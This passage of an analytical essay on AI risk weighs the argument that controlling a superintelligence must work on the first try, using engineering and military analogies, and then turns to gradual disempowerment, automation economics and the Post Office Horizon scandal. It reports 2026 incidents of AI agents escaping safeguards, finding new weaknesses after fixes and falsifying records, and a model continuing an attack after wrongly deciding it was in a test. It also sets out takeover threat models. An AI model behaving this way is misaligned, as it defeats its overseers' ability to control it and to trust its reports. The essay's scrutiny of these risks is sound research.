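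If the errors are systematic, a second copy of the same system is a poor check because it will make the same mistake. The 737 MAX is a better comparison here. MCAS responded to its faulty vane the same way each time, and another copy of the program reading the same vane would have done the same. Engineers had to find the flaw in the design and remove it, and it did not return.

The events of July are hard to fit into either group. MCAS did not look for another way to push the nose down when the pilots cut the power to the tail, but after OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, its agents found a new one within a day or so of restarting. Industrial accidents offer little guidance about machines that search for ways around their safeguards, including each new repair. Banks that fight fraud have more relevant experience, and so do the programmers of the missile shield, whom Parnas expected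 to face an enemy that would change its tactics once it saw how the defence worked.

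## Control that has to work at the first real attempt

Each time OpenAI found in July 2026 that its agents had broken out, it could shut something down, fix the weakness and continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody would have the chance to recover like this with a *superintelligence*, an AI smarter than all of humanity combined. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds one with methods like today's.

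Part of their case is a comparison with other kinds of engineering. They make it in a chapter called "A Cursed Problem", and Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, develops it further. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers usually get a new technology to work by building it, watching it fail and fixing what went wrong.
2. In some projects a serious failure ends everything, so nobody can fix the mistake and try again.
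3. Controlling a superintelligence would be such a project, because an AI that was able to kill everyone, and did, would leave nobody to make a second attempt.
4. Until then people can experiment only on weaker AI, and controls that work on weaker AI may not work on a superintelligence.
5. The controls therefore have to work the first time, in conditions nobody has tested, and people understand AI far too poorly to manage that.

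Steven Adler's review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's own summary, which describes a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it would win any fight. They say ideas for controlling it "need to work after the gap, on the first try". They do not think this is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that human science could overcome every difficulty on his list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

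The argument concerns two factors in the takeover product set out earlier. If an AI could overpower everyone, P(irretrievable, given both) is close to 1. P(control lost, given capable) is then supposed to be high because people will have had no realistic practice at controlling such an AI. Most of the dispute is about whether that lack of practice makes losing control so likely.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether calling AI a "one-shot" problem adds anything, since extinction is always irreversible. Another replied that the important question is whether trying uses up the chance to try again. If astronomers spot a dangerous asteroid early enough, people can send a mission, watch it miss and send another. They can keep trying until the asteroid arrives, so the number of attempts depends on how fast they work. Switching on a superintelligence is different because the attempt itself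 could prevent any later ones.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 and was still working six years later, when its battery began to wear out. Its engineers had foreseen problems like this, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With its antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

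Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a way of repairing mistakes is one more part that can break. He compares it to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weigh any less. An off switch or a monitoring system may likewise keep an AI under control, but if the AI disables the switch, people are back where they would have been without one. Adler makes the same point about plans to detect a misaligned AI early and turn it off, which would themselves have to work the first time. He is torn, because it seems to him that extra layers should add at least some safety.

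Viking 1 is good evidence that repair systems can fail. It gives little support to the claim that first attempts fail, because it was the first spacecraft NASA tried to land on Mars, and it landed safely and outlasted its planned 90-day mission on the surface.

Mars Observer fits the argument better. NASA lost contact with the $813 million spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the spacecraft prepared to fire its main engine. The engineers knew all the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes, and could test parts in a vacuum chamber. But no test on Earth combined a vacuum with eleven months of weightlessness. Investigators also criticised NASA for relying too heavily on designs that had worked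 well in Earth-orbiting satellites, whose missions were very different.

NASA tried again in 1996, launching Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the lost instruments, and that mission succeeded. Adler points out that a space agency can try again after a few years' work, at a cost of some hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky agrees that the loss was final only for the people who had staked their careers on that spacecraft.

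Yudkowsky's third example, the Maginot Line, is a failure that France could not undo. France began building this chain of forts along its borders in 1929. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and he thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give them time to bring up troops. They dismissed war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes quickly, and France fell within weeks.

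Yudkowsky thinks people confuse many small attempts with many chances at the whole project when they say that companies will get many tries at AI because they will release many models. Soldiers fight many small battles in a war and learn from them, but this does not give their country a second chance at the war. He makes the same distinction about business, where a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders usually run out of money or hope if the company fails.

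A reader who had consulted military historians corrected part of the story. The forts were meant to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the French army could meet it. They did so, but the army lost the battle. The error was therefore in the plan around the forts rather than the forts themselves, and France still could not go back to 1929 and change it.

Another reader described all three cases as errors that people could not correct in time. NASA lost its only means of correcting Viking 1. On Mars Observer, no sensor detected the leaking vapour, so nobody knew there was anything to correct. France misjudged how fast the Germans would come and how fast it could respond. This description is more useful than "one-shot" because engineers can check whether they would notice an AI going wrong, whether they could still act, and whether they would be fast enough. In the incidents of 2026,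 the companies were slowest at noticing the problem.

### Chicago Pile-1 and Castle Bravo

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a dangerous first attempt that worked. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay in their book's online supplement, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942. His team had stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and more than 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. The reactor had no containment building and stood in the middle of a major city.

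Fermi knew that the pile's behavior depended on the *multiplication factor*, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile leads to. The chain reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Delayed neutrons, which also mattered at Chernobyl, keep the growth slow enough to control until k reaches about 1.0065. Past that point the reaction grows too fast for anybody to respond. Fermi took the pile to 1.0006. He announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times its starting level before he shut the reactor down.

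The essay credits Fermi's understanding of the reaction rather than his safety procedures. If nobody had known about k, the neutron multiplication factor, inspectors with detailed rules would have been little help. The essay also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong, and that his mistake might have left an exclusion zone in Chicago.

This account leaves out some of what kept Chicago safe. The team had several backups, including a man with an axe ready to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and others ready to pour a neutron-absorbing liquid over the pile. Fermi and his colleagues had also learned a great deal from building many smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction. As the final pile grew, they measured its neutrons after adding new layers and calculated which layer would make it able to sustain a chain reaction.

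At Chicago Pile-1, therefore, safe tests on one side of a threshold correctly predicted what would happen on the other. The predictions held because the physicists knew from theory what to measure, and because that quantity moved steadily towards the threshold. Adler notes that nuclear scientists can calculate the point where a reaction grows out of control, but that nobody knows where the corresponding point is for AI.

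Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954, was about three times as powerful as its designers had predicted because their otherwise good theory had one gap. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would feed the fusion reaction, but they expected lithium-7 to do almost nothing, and it fed the reaction too. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States had successfully exploded a building-sized hydrogen device in 1952, but that device used no lithium, so that test could not have revealed the problem.

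The designers of Castle Bravo understood their bomb much better than anyone understands a current AI model, but they still missed the importance of lithium-7. They survived, and later designers took it into account.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, agrees that there will be a first attempt at which failure would be fatal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complained that Yudkowsky often slides from this claim to the different claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot, because researchers can build small models of the ways alignment might fail and test remedies on them, as they do in other fields.

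Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint and restated his view in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2026 post. He thinks each new level of AI capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on what people have done with the weaker systems before it, including research on alignment and work to make the rest of the world harder to attack. People face this risk a limited number of times, until there is a catastrophe or they have AI they can trust to handle the problem from then on. Marks thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining how such preparation might be useless, but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting it to help.

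In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They manage this by practising in less dangerous situations that are similar enough to teach them what they need. Before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. Carlsmith recognises that the worry about AI is that nobody can rehearse like this.

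Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never claimed people would learn nothing, and that the issue is whether they will learn enough. One defender compares the criticism to accusing a painter of forgetting that paintings earn money when she asks whether she will sell enough of them to pay the rent. This is a fair defence of the 2026 post, but it also makes the post less conclusive. The disagreement becomes one about how much people will learn and how much they need to learn, and Yudkowsky does not estimate either.

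The chance that control works at the first real attempt depends heavily on how likely tests are to reveal each flaw and how likely a remaining flaw is to be fatal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system for controlling a superintelligence starts with ten hidden flaws. Tests on weaker AI reveal each flaw with probability t, independently of the others, and engineers fix every flaw they find. If any remaining flaw would be fatal, the system works only if the tests reveal all ten, which has probability t¹⁰. If backups reduce each remaining flaw's chance of being fatal to one in five, the probability that no remaining flaw is fatal is (1 − 0.2 × (1 − t))¹⁰.

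| Chance that tests reveal a given flaw | Success if every remaining flaw is fatal | Success if one in five is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |

Engineers who have a 90% chance of finding each of ten flaws will learn a great deal from tests, as Christiano expects, but without backups they would still fail about two times in three, as Yudkowsky fears. Both can be right about how much tests teach. The result also depends on the number of flaws, and with only two the engineers would fail 19% of the time. Backups help most where tests are poor, but only if they do not fail for the same reason as the system they protect.

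The example makes the engineers' task look too easy in one respect, because it assumes every flaw is equally likely to show up in a test. A flaw that appears only in an AI powerful enough to win could not show up in tests of a weaker one. If even one of the ten flaws is like that and is fatal, perfect tests for the other nine do not help.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

Yudkowsky thinks the most important flaws may well show only once an AI is powerful. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't reveal whether he would steal a billion, because he can tell which sum is worth stealing. Likewise, a weak AI that wanted power could work out that it would lose a fight with humanity, and so behave well while it was weak. Good behaviour in tests would then reveal little about what it would do once it could win.

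Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, considers this a huge difference between AI and almost every other kind of engineering. A crash-test dummy can stand in for a driver because the car works the same way with either one inside. AI models, however, sometimes reason about whether they are being tested. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models did so and continued an attack after wrongly concluding that it was in a test.

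Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI judging its own strength correctly. Marks expected AI systems to start deceiving people before they were good at it, which would give people some chances to catch them. Carlsmith likewise suggests that people might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from the attempt. The incidents of 2026 give this some support, because the records that OpenAI's agents falsified were easy to spot. But people would catch only the clumsy attempts this way. If they then trained models until those attempts stopped, they could not easily tell whether the models had become honest or better at hiding.

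Kraus (2025) objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if there were a clean break between AI that people can safely study and AI powerful enough to defeat them. He finds no clear reason to expect one. If capability grows gradually, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and researchers may be able to improve their methods with each generation. Kraus suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining a sudden jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

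A gradual change can still have a sudden effect. A river may rise by a centimetre an hour, but a town behind a flood wall stays dry until the water reaches the top. Similarly, AI might improve steadily until it could win a conflict, and then behave differently because it could win. Kraus is right, though, that gradual progress gives people more time and more relevant tests. How much the tests help depends on whether researchers can measure a quantity that changes steadily as the danger approaches, as Fermi could.

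The most likely source of such a measurement is interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model. Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in it, because a researcher who can see an AI planning to deceive people does not have to wait for it to act. A commenter replying to him under Yudkowsky's post predicts that a company that caught its AI doing this would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. OpenAI paused its training runs for safety reasons in 2026, so companies do sometimes stop, but these pauses do not show how long a company would hold off while a rival caught up.

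More than one attempt may have to succeed. Kokotajlo thinks that with a single critical attempt, and no problems beyond people's usual overconfidence, humanity would have about a two in three chance of surviving. If a second attempt were equally risky and independent, the chance of surviving both would be (2/3)², or 44%. He expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI may help to build the next, and a mistake at any stage could be fatal. Once he includes competition between companies and how little anybody understands AI, he puts the chance that current plans fail at 80% or 90%, though he admits he has no good way to calculate this. Later attempts would be less risky if success at one made the next easier, as Marks expects.

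Kokotajlo describes two ways to improve the odds. People can make the critical attempt less of a first by running realistic tests that the AI cannot recognise as tests, or less critical by adding layers of monitoring that keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Carlsmith discusses the second way in terms of a *decisive strategic advantage*, which AI systems have if they could disempower humanity by trying. He asks whether they must gain one at some point, and thinks people should at least try to keep any single system from doing so. Yudkowsky replies that any such plan, including using several AIs to restrain each other, would itself have to work the first time. That is true, but plans can differ greatly in how likely they are to work.

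### The German attack also had to work

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the Maginot Line is an awkward example, because Germany also had only one attempt at invading France, and it succeeded. Having a single attempt cannot by itself make failure likely, since both sides in a war have one and usually one of them wins. The difficulty depends on the project itself and on how much practice differs from the real thing. The commenter still agrees with Yudkowsky that controlling a superintelligence would be very difficult.

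An AI attempting a takeover might also have only one try and no rehearsal, as with the first use of the missile shield. Some readers thought this weakened Yudkowsky's case. Others replied that a superintelligence would not need a rehearsal, just as an adult doesn't need one to beat a baby at chess. That reply holds only if the first AI to try is already vastly superior to humans, and an AI that was slightly too confident might try much earlier.

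An AI might get several attempts, but people would have to stop every one. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If people notice the first failure and shut the AI down for good, its total chance of success is 10%. If its failures go unnoticed and it can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Noticing failed attempts and responding strongly could therefore greatly reduce the risk, even if nobody made the AI itself any safer.

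### How often first attempts succeed

Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's examples prove only that a problem can be very hard despite careful engineers, good theory and plenty of tests, not how hard this problem is. Yudkowsky's defenders say that he has explained elsewhere why he expects extreme difficulty, and that this post is only about irretrievable failure. Kraus makes the related point that the book's comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security may mislead when a technology has no clear precedent.

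Choosing examples by hand also makes it easy to find whatever one is looking for. A fairer test takes every case of a clearly defined kind. Seven national or regional space programmes have sent a spacecraft towards Mars, and these were their first attempts.

| Programme | First attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1960 | The rocket failed |
| United States | Mariner 3, 1964 | The protective cover did not come off |
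| Japan | Nozomi, 1998 | It did not enter orbit |
| Europe | Mars Express, 2003 | It entered orbit, though its small lander was lost |
| China | Yinghuo-1, 2011 | The Russian spacecraft carrying it never left Earth orbit |
| India | Mars Orbiter Mission, 2013 | It entered orbit |
| United Arab Emirates | Hope, 2020 | It entered orbit |

If Europe's orbiter counts as a success, three of the seven (43%) succeeded. Without Yinghuo-1, which never had a chance to fly by itself, three of six did. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to rule out the idea that first attempts at difficult things almost never work. Still, nobody would accept odds like these with everyone's life at stake.

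The three successes are all among the four most recent attempts. By then engineers could draw on decades of other countries' missions, and both India and the Emirates had American help. Their spacecraft were new, but much of the knowledge they needed already existed. Kokotajlo likewise observes that first attempts vary in how much they differ from what came before. Being able to retry also helped. American engineers replaced Mariner 3's cover with a different design and launched Mariner 4 about three weeks later. Mariner 4 became the first spacecraft to send back close-up pictures of Mars.

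Inexperienced builders have done worse with much easier projects. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, writes in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that until about 2009 roughly half of all cubesats, very small satellites that students often build, either never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which he attributes mostly to a few serious companies and to ready-made parts that had already flown on other satellites. Yudkowsky had guessed that engineers who thought a radio link for software updates had solved their problems would have less than a 10% chance of landing a space probe. Wagner put it at about 0.3%.

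The James Webb Space Telescope shows that experienced people can build something that works on its first real attempt when they know they can't repair it. The telescope was folded to fit inside its rocket and had to open on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, far beyond the reach of astronauts. NASA counted 344 *single points of failure*, which are parts or steps without a backup whose failure could have ruined the mission. If each had a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would have been 0.99³⁴⁴, or about 3%. For a 90% chance of success, each had to be about 99.97% reliable. NASA launched the telescope on 25 December 2021, and all 344 worked.

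One success does not show that the odds were good, but this one was not due to luck alone. In 2018, engineers exposed the spacecraft to the noise of a launch, found that screws and washers had come loose, and fixed the problem on the ground. The test result applied to the real launch because engineers know very well what a launch does to a spacecraft. They could not unfold the whole telescope in weightlessness before it flew, but they could test its mechanisms one by one and calculate the effect of gravity.

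The Webb telescope is strong evidence that people can get a complicated thing right on the first try. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Webb's engineers could list the 344 parts and say what each had to do. Nobody can draw up such a list for an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted by training. NASA could also wait. The telescope flew about fourteen years later than first planned, and no competitor was about to launch one in the meantime.

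## How machines can replace people without escaping control

The arguments about first attempts concern a moment when a machine turns against people and they either stop it or fail to. Machines could also end up in charge without such a moment, because people can gradually hand over work and decisions, even to machines that are not good at the work.

### Kaczynski's passage

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across a well-known version of this argument in a book by Ray Kurzweil. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) explains that readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had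 to confront it.

Kaczynski starts by postulating that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Machines then do all the work, and either they make their own decisions or people keep control of them. In the first case, he does not suppose that people would knowingly give up power or that machines would seize it. He expects people to drift into dependence:

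1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more.
2. Society becomes so complicated that people can no longer understand the decisions needed to keep it running.
3. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

In the second case, a small elite controls the large machines and no longer needs anybody else's work. The elite may kill everyone else, let their numbers dwindle, or look after them kindly. Kaczynski thought that even the people it looked after would have the status of domestic animals.

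Nothing breaks in either case. Joy connected the passage with Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will, but his example of antibiotics fits the passage better. Doctors overused antibiotics because they worked so well, and this bred resistant bacteria. Joy also consulted his friend Danny Hillis, a co-founder of a supercomputer company, who said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but the drift Kaczynski described depends on people getting used to each step.

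The weak point in Kaczynski's argument is the move from dependence to powerlessness. A city depends on its water supply and cannot turn it off, but its residents can still replace the pipes one street at a time and vote out whoever runs the system badly. Dependence makes people powerless only if they also lose the ability to repair, replace or redirect what they depend on. Kaczynski's second step is meant to cover this, but he says little about why people could not slow down before reaching that point.

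### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a fuller explanation. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human workers and thinkers.
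3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and AI may follow them more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and new laws can bring in more money.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even enough to stay alive.

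In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI replaced most labour, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

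Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even unpleasant rulers a reason to provide schools and some political rights. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to provide them. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose ten companies sell to one another's workers. A company that replaces its staff saves £5 million, but the people it dismisses buy less, which costs each of the ten companies £1 million. The company therefore gains £4 million, whatever the others do. But if all ten replace their staff, each saves £5 million and loses £10 million. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers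 with fewer skilled people and even more reason to automate.

In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich while the economy increasingly serves purposes other than their own. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, had predicted much the same of competing robot industries. But Moravec also thought that governments could tax those industries and support everyone in style, perhaps for a long time.

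Like Kaczynski, Kulveit and colleagues assume that the technology works. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such accounts openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters most for the later steps, because AI that stalled halfway would leave people with work that only they could do, and so with bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If progress stopped during the rise, workers would be better off than before. But the model also implies that rising wages don't show that people have escaped the problem.

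People can also keep a good deal of power without doing paid work. Pensioners in rich democracies vote, own property and defend their pensions, although employers no longer need them. Their example is less reassuring because they can count on the sympathy of workers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway's government draws much of its income from oil and gas, and the country has remained a democracy, while rulers in several other oil states have used such income to avoid answering to their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

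If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them for help in keeping control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual systems would be enough. In the example of the ten companies, each could have a perfectly loyal AI adviser, and each adviser would correctly recommend replacing the staff. To avoid this, the companies need a rule that binds all ten. Countries have made such rules for child labour and minimum wages, but a rule that binds rival countries is harder to enforce.

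Much therefore depends on how badly competition hurts anyone who holds back. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. Yet governments have protected unprofitable farms for generations without ruining their countries. I think the danger is real, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the competitive pressure would be, and their conclusion that the loss would be permanent requires that pressure to be very strong almost everywhere.

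### So-so automation

Kaczynski assumed more than he needed. For people to hand over their work, somebody only has to think that a machine is slightly cheaper.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates several effects of technology on the demand for workers. Automation has a *displacement effect*, because machines take over tasks that people did, and a *productivity effect*, because lower costs let companies sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. New technology can also have a *reinstatement effect* by creating tasks that people do better than machines. *Automation and work* (2019), a set of slides on the same framework, describes the worst case for workers as "so-so technologies", which displace many people and raise productivity very little.

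Suppose a factory's only cost is the wages of 100 equally paid workers, and a machine can replace 25 of them. A so-so machine costs almost as much as the 25 workers, so the factory's costs fall by 1%. A brilliant machine costs a fifth as much as the workers, so costs fall by 20%. The factory passes the whole saving on to customers, who buy 2% more for every 1% off the price.

| | So-so machine | Brilliant machine |
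|---|---|---|
| Workers needed for the old output | 75 | 75 |
| Fall in price | 1% | 20% |
| Rise in sales | 2% | 40% |
| Workers needed for the new output | 76.5 | 105 |

Both machines displace the same number of people at first, but only the brilliant one brings their jobs back. If customers bought no more of the product, the brilliant machine would also leave 75 jobs at this factory, but customers would have money left over to spend elsewhere, which could create jobs there. The so-so machine leaves them hardly any extra money. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore reject the common idea that brilliant technologies are the ones that threaten employment.

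Acemoglu and Restrepo disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about what happens once machines become very good. In the factory, higher sales create jobs because 75% of the tasks still need a person. If machines could do those tasks as well, higher sales would only add machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimism about brilliant technology therefore depends on people still having tasks they do better or more cheaply than machines.

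A so-so machine, such as a self-service till, can work exactly as its maker promised and still save its owner very little. Faults can also prevent the expected gain. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's decision to fully automate its Californian assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, later admitted it was a mistake.

Tesla had a strong reason to notice the problem because it paid for the delays itself. An organisation may keep believing that its machine is good value if other people bear the losses from the machine's mistakes.

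### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, who had kept their accounts on paper. Their contracts made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they repay almost any shortfall Horizon showed.

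Some of the shortfalls did not exist. For years, a fault that engineers named after Callendar Square in Falkirk could stop one till in a branch from registering what another had done, so that a transfer of money went through twice. In 2015 a user in Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded £8,000 in cash and pressed the key again when the screen did not clear. Horizon recorded the money four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office long denied it.

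A subpostmaster who found a shortfall could pay it from her own savings, or sign accounts she knew were wrong so that she could keep trading. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and saw it double as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Such pleas looked like confessions and made Horizon seem more trustworthy.

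A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead gives about 1,000 as the number of prosecutions, 50 to 60 of which did not end in conviction, and reports that 236 people went to prison.

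Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. At least 59 people had considered suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* describes Martin Griffiths, who took his own life in 2013, at 59, after the Post Office falsely accused him of stealing £100,000 from his branch in Cheshire.

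Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless, in his words, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some employees also knew of faults in the version that replaced it in 2010. Williams has not yet said who was to blame. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together, after the people he criticises have had a chance to respond. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 if they get enough money and staff.

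More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and won a £58 million settlement in 2019, most of which went on legal costs. That December a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. In 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single law.

Horizon was useful and usually right, which made innocent subpostmasters harder to believe. Suppose an accounting system wrongly reports a large shortfall at one branch in 1,000 each year, and one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals. A network of 14,000 branches would then have 14 innocent suspects and 14 thieves every year, with the same evidence against all of them. Anyone who assumes the system is always right will accuse all 28, and half of the accusations will be false, even though 99.9% of branches had no false shortfall.

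Horizon's bugs could send people to prison only because the Post Office treated the system's figures as certain. When Horizon showed an unexplained shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted people who could not explain the difference. If it had treated the shortfall as a possible error, its staff would have looked for the cause and sometimes written off the money. Each conviction also reinforced this assumption, because it seemed to confirm that subpostmasters were stealing. In an address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report, Williams traced the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon".

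Horizon was Karpf's second failure mode at its worst. The system was not capable enough for its job, and the Post Office had already organized itself around it. Horizon never escaped control, since the Post Office could have corrected it or stopped relying on it at any time. Subpostmasters emptied their savings to make their accounts match Horizon's faulty figures, much as Lanier had noticed people rearranging their finances to suit poor credit-rating programs.

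### The presumption that a computer is right

A change in English law made it easier to rely on Horizon. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions might fail on technical grounds, and it "got its way". The repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

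Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked the public for views on reform, sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Subpostmasters had little hope of doing so, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

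Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back in February 2026. The following month she proposed a more flexible rule, under which a court could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew this proposal on 10 March, after the minister indicated that she would rather deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, welcomed the minister's efforts but said that her approach left the presumption in place. The bill has since become law.

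The reform has moved slowly since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026), from a meeting ten days after the debate, include no item on computer evidence. Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish said in the March debate that Capture ran from floppy disks that could be corrupt and that the program itself was faulty.

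Successive governments have objected that nearly all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so a stricter rule could delay the courts. Requiring an expert witness to explain how every text message reached a phone would indeed be impractical. Baroness Kidron's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, is that the more the courts use computer evidence, the more important it is that such evidence is not above the law. The minister's own comparison of other countries also weakens the objection. It found that French prosecutors must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Courts in both countries continue to function with these requirements in place.

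The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills because she was familiar with how they worked. A Post Office or Fujitsu witness could probably have vouched for Horizon in the same way. A better rule would give defendants access to records of known faults and make the organisation holding them explain them.

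### Forster's Machine

The subpostmasters suffered because people trusted a machine that was still running, whereas the people in E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" trust one that is about to stop.

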